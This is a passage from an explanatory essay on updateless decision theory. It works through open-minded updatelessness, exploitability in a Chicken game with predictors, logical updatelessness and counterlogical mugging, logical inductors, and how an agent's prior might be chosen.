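Awareness growth also differs from working out the consequences of what one already believes. Someone who wonders for the first time whether the world is a computer simulation has added a possibility. If she later accepts an argument that simulated people would far outnumber everyone else, and raises her estimate of its probability, she has only reasoned about a possibility she already had. In practice, the two are often hard to tell apart. A forecaster who estimates the chance of a coup from past frequencies may never have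 thought of earthquakes as a trigger, but those frequencies may already include coups that followed earthquakes. In that case, thinking of earthquakes gives her no reason to change her estimate.

An agent could try to prepare by giving some probability to a catch-all, "something I haven't thought of". Many philosophers consider such catch-alls defective and conclude that orthodox Bayesianism needs amending, though de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that orthodox Bayesianism suits awareness growth well as it stands. A catch-all can make an agent slower to commit, but the agent still has to decide what to do about an existing commitment once it thinks of a specific new possibility.

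### What the agent keeps and what it revises

A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and sticks to its policy. This makes it consistent over time, but if its prior left out something important, it will follow a bad policy indefinitely. It may also have no policy to follow, for example if a newly discovered rule forbids the move it had planned. Macé and colleagues suggest that in such cases it could become open-minded, or pick the permitted policy closest to the old one.

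Closed-mindedness can also make an agent easier to exploit. Suppose Bob proposes how to split 10 between himself and Alice, and both get nothing if she rejects his offer. Alice fears conflict, so she commits to accepting any offer above 2. Bob predicts this, offers slightly more than 2, and keeps nearly 8. Yudkowsky has proposed a better policy, in which she accepts low offers only some of the time. If she accepts an offer of 2 with probability 0.6, Bob expects 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 from making it, less than the 5 he gets from an even split. A closed-minded Alice who learns of this policy after committing can't switch to it.

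An open-minded agent does reconsider. The definition has two parts, and both refer to "time 0", the standpoint from which the agent decided to become updateless. An agent has open-minded priors if, whenever its awareness grows, it replaces its prior with the one that it now thinks it should have assigned at time 0 over all the possibilities it is now aware of. An agent follows ex-ante optimal open-minded updatelessness (OMU) if, at every point where its awareness has grown, it does two things:

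1. It adopts open-minded priors.
2. From then on it follows the policy that is best by those priors, judged from time 0, among the policies that are still available.

"Ex ante" means "judged beforehand". A policy is available if it is consistent with what the agent has done so far. An agent that has already paid a threatener can no longer adopt a policy of never paying that threatener, but it can adopt a policy of refusing to pay the next one.

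The agent therefore keeps its commitment to choose policies from the standpoint of time 0, but the policy it chooses can change. In counterfactual mugging, an open-minded agent that learns that the coin fell tails still pays the 100, because it had always counted tails as a possibility and the policy of paying was worth 450 before the toss. But if it then thinks for the first time of the rival predictor who rewards people who would have refused, it asks what probability it should have given this rival before the toss, and it stops paying if the answer is above 9/29, or about 31%.

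Open-minded updatelessness is close to the version of Meacham's cohesive decision theory in which the initial credences are those the agent ought to have had. It adds that the agent's view of what it ought to have believed changes as it thinks of more possibilities.

Macé and colleagues take the method for choosing the new prior as given. They prefer an agent that has general principles for assigning a prior to any list of possibilities and reapplies them each time the list grows. Rules for choosing a new prior are hard to justify. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* (2022), finds that an agent's response to awareness growth is much less constrained than its response to new evidence. The agent may also change its principles on reflection, which the formal definition doesn't cover. A broader version, "really open-minded updatelessness", would let the agent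 revise its plans in any way that a maximally wise version of itself would endorse. An agent that defines this wise version too early could lock in its mistakes. For instance, it might define wisdom in terms of priors and later decide that priors are the wrong way to think about belief.

### A game of Chicken with a predictor

Macé and colleagues illustrate the theory with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each may swerve or dare to keep going. Alice plays against a predictor that perfectly foresees her policy and chooses its best response. The predictor moves first, and Alice sees its move before making her own. Her payoffs are as follows.

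| | Predictor swerves | Predictor dares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice swerves | Slightly below 0 | −1 |
| Alice dares | 0 | −10 |

If Alice decides only after seeing the predictor's move, she will swerve when it dares, because swerving loses less than crashing. The predictor therefore dares, and she gets −1. If her policy is to dare whatever happens, the predictor foresees that daring would lead to a crash, so it swerves and she gets 0. She is in the same position as the agent in the threat game, with daring in place of refusing.

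Now suppose that Alice might be facing another type of predictor, which dares no matter what her policy is. Macé and colleagues call this type "crazy" and the other "normal". A crazy predictor need not be irrational. It may have committed itself to daring because of some idea about fairness that Alice has never considered, and the type also includes predictors that dare by mistake because they wrongly expected her to swerve. Let p be Alice's prior probability that the predictor is crazy. The two policies worth comparing are:

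- always dare: (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−10) = −10p
- dare if the predictor swerves, swerve if it dares: (1 − p) × (−1) + p × (−1) = −1

Under the second policy the normal predictor also dares, because it foresees that Alice will swerve, so she loses 1 against either type. Policies that have her swerve when the predictor swerves never do better than these two. If she always dares, her average loss is 10p, which is 0.5 at p = 0.05 and 2 at p = 0.2, so always daring is better when p is below 1/10.

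The earlier condition for refusing a threat, 10r < q, gives the same answer. Here q, the probability that the predictor dares if Alice would give way, is 1. The probability that it dares if she would not give way, r, is p, because only the crazy type dares in that case.

### When Alice discovers the crazy type during the game

In the next version, Alice starts out aware only of the normal predictor. By her prior, always daring is worth 0, and she expects the predictor to swerve. When it dares instead, which she thought it couldn't do in response to her policy, the surprise makes her think of the crazy type. She might have thought of other explanations, such as having misperceived the move, but the example includes only this one. Macé and colleagues represent the game using the framework from *Dynamic unawareness and rationalizable behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2013), which allows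 players to differ in what they are aware of.

Alice's policy now needs an instruction for each of three situations, because a situation includes what she is aware of as well as what she has seen:

- The predictor has swerved, and she knows only of the normal type.
- The predictor has dared, and she knows only of the normal type.
- The predictor has dared, and she knows of both types.

The middle situation exists only in her imagination before the game. Once the predictor actually dares, she becomes aware of the crazy type, so her behaviour depends on the last instruction. The normal predictor is aware of everything and can foresee this.

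After the dare, open-minded Alice asks what probability p she should have given the crazy type at time 0. If she thinks she should have divided her belief equally among the types she can name, p is 1/2, always daring is worth −5, and she swerves. A more careful Alice might consider what could produce a driver who prefers to crash. If she thinks there was a 10% chance that evolution would favour such drivers, and that half of all drivers would be crazy if it did, p is 0.05 and she dares. Neither calculation uses the dare as evidence. The dare made her aware of the crazy type, but p is the probability she should have given that type before she saw the dare.

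This separates the open-minded agent from both a closed-minded agent and one that updates. If each has just seen the predictor dare, they behave as follows:

| Agent | If p should have been 0.05 | If p should have been 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Updates on the dare | Swerves | Swerves |
| Closed-minded | Dares | Dares |
| Open-minded | Dares | Swerves |

At p = 0.05, open-minded Alice dares even though she can tell that she will crash and lose 10. A normal predictor would have foreseen her policy and swerved, so the one in front of her must be crazy. She still dares because, judged from time 0, the policy of daring loses 0.5 on average, while swerving loses 1. Open-mindedness changes her behaviour only if the rebuilt prior makes a different policy best, and it doesn't make her more willing to act on what she has seen.

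### How a normal predictor can exploit open-mindedness

Suppose that p should have been 0.2. The normal predictor works out what Alice will do:

1. If it swerves, she never thinks of the crazy type, and she dares.
2. If it dares, she thinks of the crazy type, rebuilds her prior, and finds that swerving is now the better policy.
3. It therefore dares, and she swerves and loses 1.

A closed-minded Alice would have dared in step 2. The normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, and she would have lost nothing. The open-minded Alice loses 1 to a predictor that isn't crazy, because it made her aware that a crazy one was possible. The predictor doesn't have to deceive her, since she would be right to take the crazy type seriously.

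Macé and colleagues define this weakness generally. An agent is awareness growth-exploitable if, for some priors and some type of adversary, two things hold:

- The adversary's best policy increases the agent's awareness.
- Against that type of adversary, the policies that the agent then thinks best have a strictly lower expected value than the ones it thought best before, with both values calculated in its new state of awareness.

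In Chicken, the policy Alice thought best before the dare is worth 0 against the normal predictor, and the one she thinks best afterwards is worth −1. She is therefore exploitable whenever p is above 1/10. Below that threshold she dares even after thinking of the crazy type, so a normal predictor gains nothing by bringing it to her attention.

A closed-minded Alice avoids this exploitation because she never revises her policy. Macé and colleagues also define a compromise, unexploitable OMU, in which an agent follows the ex-ante optimal open-minded policy unless revising its policy would make it exploitable. In that case, it accepts only policies that it found acceptable before its awareness grew. In Chicken, the unexploitable Alice dares for every value of p.

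At p = 0.2, no policy can satisfy both standards. After a dare, Alice must respond to the crazy type and the normal type in the same way. Compared with always daring, swerving loses 1 against the normal type and saves 9 against the crazy type, for an expected gain of −0.8 + 1.8 = 1, so ex-ante optimality requires her to swerve. Unexploitability depends only on how she fares against the normal type, so it requires her to dare. The same conflict arises whenever an adversary can cause a discovery that makes the agent change its policy, if the change is worth making on average over all possible worlds but harmful in the worlds that contain the adversary.

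Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal version because they think the unexploitable version gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. If Alice endorses her rebuilt prior and refuses to follow policies that are worse according to that prior, she has to accept that adversaries will sometimes take advantage of her. She also does no worse than a fully aware Alice with the same prior, who knew about both types of predictor from the start. That Alice would have chosen to swerve when dared, so the normal predictor would have dared her and she would also have lost 1. An agent that finds such exploitation intolerable would have to say that the fully aware Alice should never swerve either, however common crazy predictors are.

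Critics reply that in a contest of commitments, any way of revoking a commitment is a disadvantage, because a normal opponent has a reason to dare if it knows that Alice might relent. This is true, and it is why she loses 0.8 on average to normal predictors at p = 0.2. Whether the 1.8 that she saves against crazy ones makes up for this loss depends on how good her prior is. Suppose that she sets p at 1/2 by dividing her belief equally, but only one predictor in a hundred is really crazy. She then swerves and loses 1 every time, when always daring would have lost her only 0.1 on average. Bad principles for setting priors can therefore make the open-minded Alice worse off than the closed-minded one.

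### Is a rebuilt prior suspect?

A more basic objection is that there may be no good way to rebuild the prior. Alice has to work out what she should have believed before she saw the predictor dare, using concepts she has only because it dared. Critics doubt that she can cleanly set aside the evidence while keeping the insight that came with it. The same problem arises in mathematics. If Alice learns a proposition and its proof at the same moment, she has to ask what probability she should have given the proposition before she knew it was true, and nobody knows how to answer that in general. Defenders respond that every theory that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims has this difficulty, so it is not a special objection to open-mindedness.

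The critics also worry that adversaries can choose what Alice becomes aware of. By threatening her with something she has never imagined, an opponent can add a possibility to her prior that makes giving in the best policy, and others may compete to do the same. This could restart the race to commit first that updatelessness was supposed to help with. Defenders answer that an opponent can do this only by showing Alice something new. If she already knows that crazy predictors exist, another dare doesn't change her prior, whereas an agent that updates responds to every dare. They add that the only incentive this gives opponents is to make her aware of things she would have wanted to know at the outset.

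This last reply is weaker than it looks, because an opponent can make Alice aware of some possibilities and not others. Suppose there is also a "punisher", a predictor that swerves for anyone who would always dare and imposes a loss of 10 on anyone who would swerve when dared. Let the right prior be 0.6 for the normal type, 0.2 for the crazy type and 0.2 for the punisher.

| Policy | Normal (0.6) | Crazy (0.2) | Punisher (0.2) | Expected value |
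| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | 0 | −2 |
| Swerve when dared | −1 | −1 | −10 | −2.8 |

A fully aware Alice would always dare, and so would an Alice who knew only of the normal type. But if a normal predictor makes her aware of the crazy type alone, and she gives it probability 0.2, she calculates an expected payoff of −2 for daring and −1 for swerving. She then switches to swerving, which is worse by the full prior. Open-minded updatelessness gives her the best policy for the possibilities she knows of, so learning of only some of the others can leave her with a worse policy than learning of none. A closed-minded agent avoids this mistake only by luck, since it would do badly if its initial list of possibilities were the misleading one.

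Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) gives a different argument for changing the prior, which is that agents are still working out which prior they endorse.

### Does it reach back past a reform?

In the Chicken example, Alice becomes updateless at the beginning of the game, before she sees the predictor's move. Macé and colleagues then assume that, whatever policy she considers, the predictor plays its best response to that policy with certainty. They make the assumption even if the predictor acted earlier by the clock. It allows Alice's policy to determine what the predictor did, so it already settles the question that Monday's threat raises. Their formula for the value of a policy σ is

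U(σ) = Σ p(σ → o) × u(o), summed over outcomes o,

where p(σ → o) is the probability of o on the supposition that Alice follows σ. They leave open what this supposition means, so evidential and functional agents can both use the formula. A causal agent would count only the outcomes that its choice of policy brings about, and for that agent it matters where time 0 lies.

The threatener copies the agent's code on Monday, and the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday. Suppose that on Tuesday the agent has never imagined that anyone could hold an old copy. It believes that every threatener will inspect the new code, so it installs a policy of refusing all threats. When the demand arrives on Wednesday, the agent realises for the first time that somebody can commit to a threat on the basis of the old code.

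If time 0 is Tuesday, the open-minded agent asks what probability it should have given this possibility on Tuesday. If the answer is 40%, a causal agent reaches the same result as one that had foreseen the threat on Tuesday. It concludes that it should have written "pay" for Monday's threats, and it pays. Its reform had accidentally left it with a policy of refusing them, and open-mindedness corrected that oversight. If the threatener had expected payment, a closed-minded agent would have refused and lost 10. But a threatener that could foresee the reform, the oversight and the refusal would not have made the threat.

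If time 0 is Sunday, the agent's policy would have been in the code that the threatener copied, so the agent refuses to pay. But the agent may meet a crazy threatener, who commits to the threat whatever the agent would do. Refusing is better only if 10r < q, where r is the probability of meeting a crazy threatener and q is the probability that an agent who would pay faces a threat. Here q is 0.4, so r must be below 0.04.

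An evidential agent can manage with a later time 0, as long as it comes before the agent learns of the threat, because it counts its policy as evidence about Monday's prediction. The possible cases for Monday's threat, leaving out crazy threateners, are these:

| Time 0 | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunday, before anyone copies the code | Refuses | Refuses |
| Tuesday, after the copying but before the agent learns of the threat | Pays | Refuses |
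| Wednesday, after the demand arrives | Pays | Pays |

The result in each row doesn't depend on whether the agent had thought of such threats by time 0. Open-mindedness lets the agent assign a probability to a threat it had failed to imagine and then respond as if it had foreseen that threat, so a causal agent that reforms on Tuesday pays.

The definition of OMU allows an agent to take Sunday as its time 0, or a point before anyone wrote its code. But Macé and colleagues define time 0 as the standpoint from which the agent goes updateless, and a causal agent that reforms on Tuesday goes updateless on Tuesday. To resist Monday's threat, it would need a separate reason to judge its policies from a time before its reform. An agent that adopts OMU may later prefer to become closed-minded, for example because other agents find a fixed policy easier to predict.

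## Can an agent reason from a state of logical ignorance it has already left?

An agent can learn of a threat through computation, without observing it. Suppose an evidential agent has received no demand by Tuesday but obtains the threatener's program. The program predicts its victims by a quick shortcut, so the agent can run it on a copy of its own old code, and the output is "commit". The probability of a threat is now 1 under either policy, so the agent will pay. An hour earlier, it would have chosen to refuse, because it still counted its policy as evidence about Monday's prediction. To choose refusal now, the agent would have to reason as if it had never run the program, because setting aside its observations isn't enough. Decision theorists call setting aside computations in this way logical updatelessness.

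### Why calculations are harder to set aside than observations

After a coin lands tails, an agent can go back to the probability it gave heads before the toss, because heads was a consistent possibility. Going back to an earlier prior doesn't restore uncertainty about a digit of pi, because standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1. Even the earliest standard prior already settles every digit of pi and the output of every program. Real agents are unsure about such facts only because they have limited time to compute. To return to logical ignorance, an agent has to recreate the beliefs of a reasoner that has computed less.

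Withholding a logical fact from an agent doesn't ensure that it reasons in ignorance of that fact. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, points out that an agent that hasn't been told a digit of pi might compute it while searching for the best policy. The agent is itself a computation, so it can't be independent of all computations. In *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*, he builds an agent out of a part that produces logical facts and a part that chooses a policy for responding to them. He considers the attempt a failure because an agent can know the results of computations without knowing which logical theory it is in.

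Delegation is also a problem. In the usual models of UDT, the agent is as good at reasoning at the start as it will ever be. It can write out a response to every possible observation, and its later selves only have to look up the right one. If the later selves can compute more, the first agent can't write such a table. It has to choose a program for them to run, and it can't foresee everything the program will do. Garrabrant compares this agent to a person who wants a more powerful AI system to act on their behalf.

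### A mugging that depends on a digit of pi

Like Carlsmith, Nesov makes counterfactual mugging depend on a digit of pi, the 10,000th, in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. The predictor asks the agent for $100 if the digit is even, and gives it $10,000 if the digit is odd and the agent would have paid if it were even. *Doubts about Updatelessness* calls this kind of case counterlogical mugging.

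An agent that has no idea what the digit is has an expected gain of $4,950 from a policy of paying, as with a fair coin. Paying remains the better policy as long as the agent assigns a probability below 100/101, or about 99%, to the digit being even. But an agent that has worked out that the digit is even expects only to lose $100 by paying.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument for paying. An AI has to write a successor program that will face the mugging. The AI can't compute the digit of pi, but the successor will be able to. All that matters about the successor is whether it pays, so the AI is in effect deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI willing to bet on digits of pi will accept, and will write a successor that pays even after computing the digit. If that AI would refuse in the successor's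 place, it wants its successor to behave differently from itself.

But the case may not be well defined if the agent can check the digit, according to a commenter under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too*. If the digit is in fact odd, the predictor has to work out what the agent would do if it had verified that the digit was even. But an agent that checked would have found that it was odd. The predictor could imagine that the agent had checked incorrectly, but then the agent would have to doubt its own reasoning.

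*Doubts about Updatelessness* takes this objection further. Suppose that the predictor changes the digit in its imagined world. There are many ways to calculate pi, some of them so disguised that nobody would recognise them, and the predictor would have to change the result of each one. It would then have to change whatever mathematics those methods share with everything else. If it alters only the obvious calculations, the outcome depends on how the agent happens to compute:

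- An agent that uses a disguised method still gets the true digit inside the imagined world. It can tell that it is in an imagined world, and it pays there at no real cost.
- An agent that uses an obvious method gets the altered digit, believes it, and refuses.

The predictor then rewards the first agent and not the second, although both would do the same in the real world. The post concludes that such problems are unfair and have more to do with controlling the predictor's computation than with caring about impossible worlds. Demski expects the imagined world to be more consistent. In a discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, he suggests that if the digit is odd, the agent would eventually discover that it was odd, and likewise for even.

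A predictor can also be uncertain because it lacks a fact that the agent has. It then doesn't have to imagine any false mathematics, so the objection about impossible worlds doesn't apply. In Garrabrant's example from *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, the agent knows whether a certain bit is 0 or 1, while a predictor that is otherwise much more powerful thinks the two values equally likely. The agent may take 5 or 10. If the bit is 1, it also gets a large reward, say 1,000, if the predictor expects it to take the 5 when the bit is 0. An agent that always takes the 10 gets 10, while one that takes the 5 when the bit is 0 and the 10 when it is 1 gets 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1,010 = 507.5 on average. To choose the second policy, the agent has to ignore the bit it knows.

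### Letting a weaker version of the agent choose

Garrabrant proposed a way to define logical updatelessness without asking an agent to forget anything:

1. Fix a limited amount of computing power for the part of the agent that chooses the policy.
2. Let this chooser use any fact that it can work out within the limit.
3. Treat the results of harder computations as observations that it hasn't made yet.
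4. Have it choose a policy that gives a response to each way those computations might turn out.
5. When more computing power becomes available, carry out the harder computations and follow the policy.

A policy of this kind is equivalent to a single program. The policy can be written as a program that performs the hard computations and then looks up the response, and any program can serve as a policy for responding to its own output. The agent choosing the policy is therefore a weak agent deciding which program to run once it is stronger.

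Suppose that the chooser can compute only the first 1,000 digits of pi, reasons evidentially, and faces muggings on the 500th and 10,000th digits. It doesn't know the 10,000th digit, so it writes "pay" for that mugging and expects $4,950. It can compute the 500th digit. If that digit is even, the predictor really will ask for money, so the chooser writes "refuse". If it is odd, the chooser writes "pay" and collects $10,000, which costs nothing because the predictor will never actually ask. The agent is therefore updateless only about facts the chooser could not compute.

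This is very close to Son-of-CDT. An agent that can rewrite itself, and whose computing power grows, also chooses the program that its stronger later self will run. Garrabrant concludes that in this setting logical updatelessness and the "son of" operation are the same thing. If the earlier agent follows any decision theory X, the stronger agent is Son-of-X. He had found "son of" theories unsatisfying because one has to work out what program X will write and then what that program will do. A commenter replied that anyone who trusts X's decisions should also trust its decision to replace itself.

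The construction evaluates programs from the chooser's standpoint at the time it chooses. If the causal agent chooses on Tuesday, the resulting program is Son-of-CDT, which pays on Monday's threat. Limiting the agent's computing power makes no difference, since ignorance gives a causal agent no influence over the prediction. An evidential agent choosing on Tuesday refuses if it hasn't computed the output of the threatener's program, and pays if it has. For that agent, running the program has the same effect as receiving the demand.

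A causal agent would need a chooser that existed before Monday. On Wednesday it could simulate such a chooser, or reason about what one would have picked, but the construction gives it no reason to obey a chooser it never had. Another commenter made the similar point that any agent that preserves its values by modifying itself ignores alternatives that are not in the future of the modification.

### How long may the first stage think?

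Wei Dai had arrived at a similar design in January 2011, in a mailing-list note that he later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. His example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two updateless programs. Program A must decide within 10^100 steps of computation, and program B has vastly more. While B works out what follows from its own choice, it is likely to simulate A and discover A's move. B then has a proof of what A does, so it no longer treats the two choices as linked, and it defects.

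Dai thought that A should instead turn itself into another program, K, early on. K simulates the original A and B, and cooperates if and only if both turn themselves into K within a time limit. If B simulates A, it discovers that A becomes K and can then prove that A will defect unless B becomes K in time. Becoming K is therefore B's best choice, and B's extra computing power no longer leads to defection.

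UDT2, the theory Dai built on this, differs from UDT 1.1 in two ways. The agent chooses among programs it could become, and it considers the consequences of the time it spends choosing. Dai suggested that the agent periodically interrupt its mathematical reasoning to estimate the expected value of becoming each program T at that moment. One candidate is the program that keeps reasoning until the next interruption. The agent commits to another program when that program has a higher expected value than continuing to reason.

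He has since said that he isn't very happy with UDT2. In reply to Garrabrant, he described a dilemma about how much computing the first stage should do. If it does too little, its probabilities for logical facts are noisy and it may make a terrible choice. If it does too much, it may learn facts, including other agents' commitments, that weaken its position in acausal bargaining, in which agents reach agreements by reasoning about each other without communicating.

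This can produce an arms race between the builders of rival AI systems. In Chicken, giving way loses 1 and a crash loses 10. Let s be the probability that the rival swerves in response to a commitment. Committing to dare loses 10 × (1 − s) on average, so an AI that otherwise expects to give way prefers to commit if s is above 0.9. Suppose that after a moment's thought, two AIs both put s at 0.95. Each expects to lose only 0.5 by committing, so both commit, and both lose 10. With more thought, each might have realised that the other was reasoning in the same way. But an AI that keeps thinking may discover that its rival has already committed, in which case its best response is to swerve and lose 1. Each builder therefore has an incentive to give its AI less time to think than would otherwise be best.

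Demski makes the stopping point an explicit parameter in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. His agent runs a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. After a short time, f(n), the agent uses the inductor's probabilities to choose a policy. The policy specifies how to act on the probabilities the inductor reaches by the later time n. The agent learns to pay in counterlogical mugging if the digit is too hard to compute by f(n).

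The same method handles a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor. An agent that runs the simulation before deciding will see whether the opaque box is full and take both boxes, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. Demski's agent chooses to take one box before it knows what the predictor did, at a stage simple enough for the predictor to simulate. The predictor responds to this policy by filling the box.

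Demski calls the method a dirty trick because so much depends on f, which he offers no principled way to choose. The early stage has to be late enough for the inductor's beliefs to make sense, but early enough that the agent hasn't yet learned what it should ignore. A smaller f covers muggings over easier digits, but the agent then has to take "crazier possibilities" seriously.

### Can an agent learn everything and use only some of it?

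Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, thinks this trade-off is basic to the subject. An agent that learns a digit of pi can use it wherever it matters, but if the agent lets the digit influence what it does when mugged, it gives up the 4,950 it could have expected beforehand. It could have both advantages if it knew exactly where it would need the digit. For example, if it needed the digit only for a quiz show question, it could commit to using it only there. But agents rarely know that much about their future, and they face the same choice over every fact they might learn.

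Soto argues that if an agent learns all the facts and then decides which of them to use, the same problem arises for the procedure it uses to decide. If the procedure depends on the facts, other agents can exploit the dependence. For instance, an agent that has learned of a threat and then asks whether to use this fact will find that using it cuts its loss from 10 to 1, so it will pay. If the procedure doesn't depend on the facts, the agent is being updateless about them.

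Yudkowsky objected to the idea that updateless agents should be afraid of information. As he understands it, an updateless agent responds to news as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant unless another agent would punish it specifically for learning something, and that agent would lose by doing so. Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, and said that his picture of a frightened agent had been a caricature. The trade-off he meant is whether to let an action depend on a fact. No rule settles this for every prior, so agents with different priors may choose incompatible policies and end up in conflict.

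Yudkowsky's reply is convincing for observations, since an early agent can often say how it would want to respond to a coin flip. It is less convincing for computations, because the past self would need sensible probabilities for logical facts to judge what it would want to do with a result it hadn't worked out.

A commenter on Soto's post proposed that agents update on computations but not on observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, so nobody gains by committing after a moment's thought. It still does well in ordinary Newcomb-like problems. It refuses to pay in counterlogical muggings, but the commenter expected these to be rare, and an agent that foresaw one could make a commitment or build another agent to handle it.

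Soto replied that philosophers, following W. V. Quine, doubt that there is a sharp line between facts known by reasoning and facts known by observation. This could matter for the threatener's program. If the agent runs the program itself, "commit" is the result of a computation, but if someone else runs it and sends the agent the output, "commit" is an observation. *Operationalizing FDT* describes a similar distinction, between working through an argument internally and using an external calculator, as arbitrary and ugly.

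Even with a clear line, the proposal would leave an opening for threats. The agent would set aside Wednesday's demand but pay if it had run the threatener's program, so a threatener that knew this would have a reason to publish a program its victims could run. Soto also worried that some agents would not accept the restriction, because they would see an advantage in being updateless about logic too. Commitments made in advance might be bad, because the agent would have to make them before it had thought much.

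### The early beliefs of a logical inductor

A logical inductor seems to provide the standpoint that logical updatelessness needs, because the agent can go back to an earlier stage of the inductor's computation. The inductor works like a market in which traders bet on mathematical statements and the prices serve as probabilities. It guarantees that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount, but this guarantee concerns the long run. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) points out that the inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so a policy that looks good from an early stage may be good only by accident.

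An agent that refuses a threat only when 10r < q can go wrong by reasoning from an early stage of the inductor. Suppose the true probability of a threat is q = 0.4 for an agent that would pay and r = 0 for one that would refuse, but an early stage happened to put r at 0.1. Since 10 × 0.1 is more than 0.4, an agent that reasons from this stage chooses to pay. It will go on paying even after it has worked out that threateners never threaten refusers.

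Demski and colleagues want a bad early standpoint to do less damage when the agent has better information later. They illustrate this with a variant of counterfactual mugging. The predictor tosses a biased coin, asks for $10 on heads, and on tails gives $100 if the agent would have paid. The agent starts out regarding every bias as equally likely, and the predictor lets it watch some practice tosses before the real one. Whether the agent should pay depends on how the predictor works out what the agent would have done.

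In version A, the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing the practice tosses that it actually saw. Let h be the probability of heads, given those tosses. A policy of paying is worth

100 × (1 − h) − 10h = 100 − 110h,

which is positive when h is below 10/11. If there are n practice tosses and all of them fall heads, h is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The agent is indifferent after nine heads and refuses after ten.

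In version B, the predictor calculates the total probability that the agent would pay, across every series of practice tosses it might have seen, and awards the $100 with that probability. Suppose the agent adds to its policy an instruction to pay after one particular series, which had probability w at the outset. This raises the chance of the prize by w if the final toss is tails. Before any practice tosses, tails has probability 1/2, so the instruction is worth 50w and costs at most 10w. The agent should therefore pay even after ten heads.

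The same updateless agent thus behaves as if it had updated in version A but not in version B, because the predictor uses the evidence only in version A. *Doubts about Updatelessness* reaches the same conclusion using a hint that is right 75% of the time. The agent gains 2 if a bit is 1, as long as it would give up 1 if the bit were 0. A policy of giving up 1 regardless of the hint is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A policy of giving up 1 only when the hint is 1 is worth 0.5 × (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1) = 0.625. The second policy is better if the predictor assumes that the hint would have been the same whether the bit was 0 or 1. If the predictor allows for the hint to have been different, the agent should choose its policy before looking at the hint.

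This fits Dai's earlier point that an updateless agent acts as if it had updated unless its choice matters in worlds that its evidence rules out. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat computations the same way, using the results of its later reasoning unless it has a good reason not to. In the threat game, the agent could then use its later discovery that threateners leave refusers alone, but it would set aside the output "commit" because that output depends on how the agent would respond.

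### What would a better starting point require?

Demski and colleagues could not yet build an agent that reasons in this way, partly because it isn't clear what counts as an observation when the agent is only thinking. An agent that thinks for longer may revise all its probabilities without learning any new statement. They therefore treat its entire belief state as the observation, so a policy assigns an act to each possible belief state.

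This leads to a problem of size. At any stage, a logical inductor assigns probabilities to a finite number of sentences. A sentence that lists all the probabilities it will have tomorrow is far longer than any of them, so the inductor has no view about how likely that state is. An updateless agent can't average over future states of belief without such probabilities. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished modification, Bayesian Logical Induction, supplies them by requiring that

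today's probability of φ = Σ (today's probability that tomorrow's prices are Q) × (the price of φ in Q),

summed over all the possible price lists Q. If the inductor thinks it equally likely that the price of φ tomorrow will be 0.9 or 0.3, for example, today's probability must be 0.6. The move from one day's beliefs to the next then counts as an ordinary update on the news of what the prices are.

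The requirement is too weak by itself. An inductor that is certain tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's also satisfies it, and so gives any change probability zero. The agent also needs sensible beliefs about what would follow from its various policies. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions would provide these, such as requiring an agent that believes a general statement to believe each instance of it. They hope to use these conditions to prove that the agent would not want to replace itself, but they have only sketched the approach.

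*Operationalizing FDT* suggests a more limited kind of forgetting. Its agent draws a graph of which logical facts depend on which others. When it considers a choice, it sets aside what it knows about anything downstream of that choice. Suppose the agent regards Monday's prediction as a prediction of the procedure it now runs. The output "commit" is then downstream of its decision whether to pay, so it sets aside its knowledge of that output and can refuse to pay. In counterlogical mugging, the digit of pi is not downstream of anything the agent decides, so the agent keeps its knowledge of the digit and refuses to pay, unless it also adopts some form of logical updatelessness.

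The agent still needs a way to draw the graph. It could look for which facts depend on which by examining how its probabilities for them are related, but this is informative only if it doesn't already know the facts. If it does, it would have to return to an earlier stage of a logical inductor, with all the problems of the inductor's early beliefs. The post instead suggests checking whether a proof of one fact would help in writing a proof of another, which the agent can do even for facts it already knows. The post has not worked this out in detail, and for now its agent relies on intuition to draw the graph.

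## Which prior should the agent use?

An agent that judges its policy from an earlier standpoint still needs a prior to estimate how likely it is to be threatened. Refusing Monday's threat is better only if 10r < q, where q is the chance that a payer faces the threat and r is the chance that a refuser does. If q is 0.4, an agent refuses if its prior puts r at 0.01 and pays if its prior puts r at 0.05. Decision theorists have tried to get these probabilities from the agent's own first beliefs, its designers' beliefs, a very broad prior that favours simple worlds, the agent's current principles, and a formula for bargaining between hypotheses.

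### First beliefs and designers' beliefs

An agent that uses its first beliefs as its prior doesn't have to invent one, because it once held those beliefs. Meacham's initial credences can be beliefs of this kind. But first beliefs depend on how the agent happened to start out, and a program that learns in stages has no obvious first moment. If an agent's first beliefs made it certain that r is 0.05, it would pay on Monday's threat, and it would still pay after watching a thousand threateners leave refusers alone.

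The designers choose the agent's policy deliberately, and can do so before anyone copies its code, so their beliefs may be a better source for its prior. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski imagines that people know exactly what humans value and how to build an updateless agent, and only need to choose its prior. A critic in his dialogue proposes that the designers use their own prior. A broader prior would make the agent sacrifice things of value for worlds the designers don't believe in. A better-informed prior would make it turn down gambles they would have wanted it to accept.

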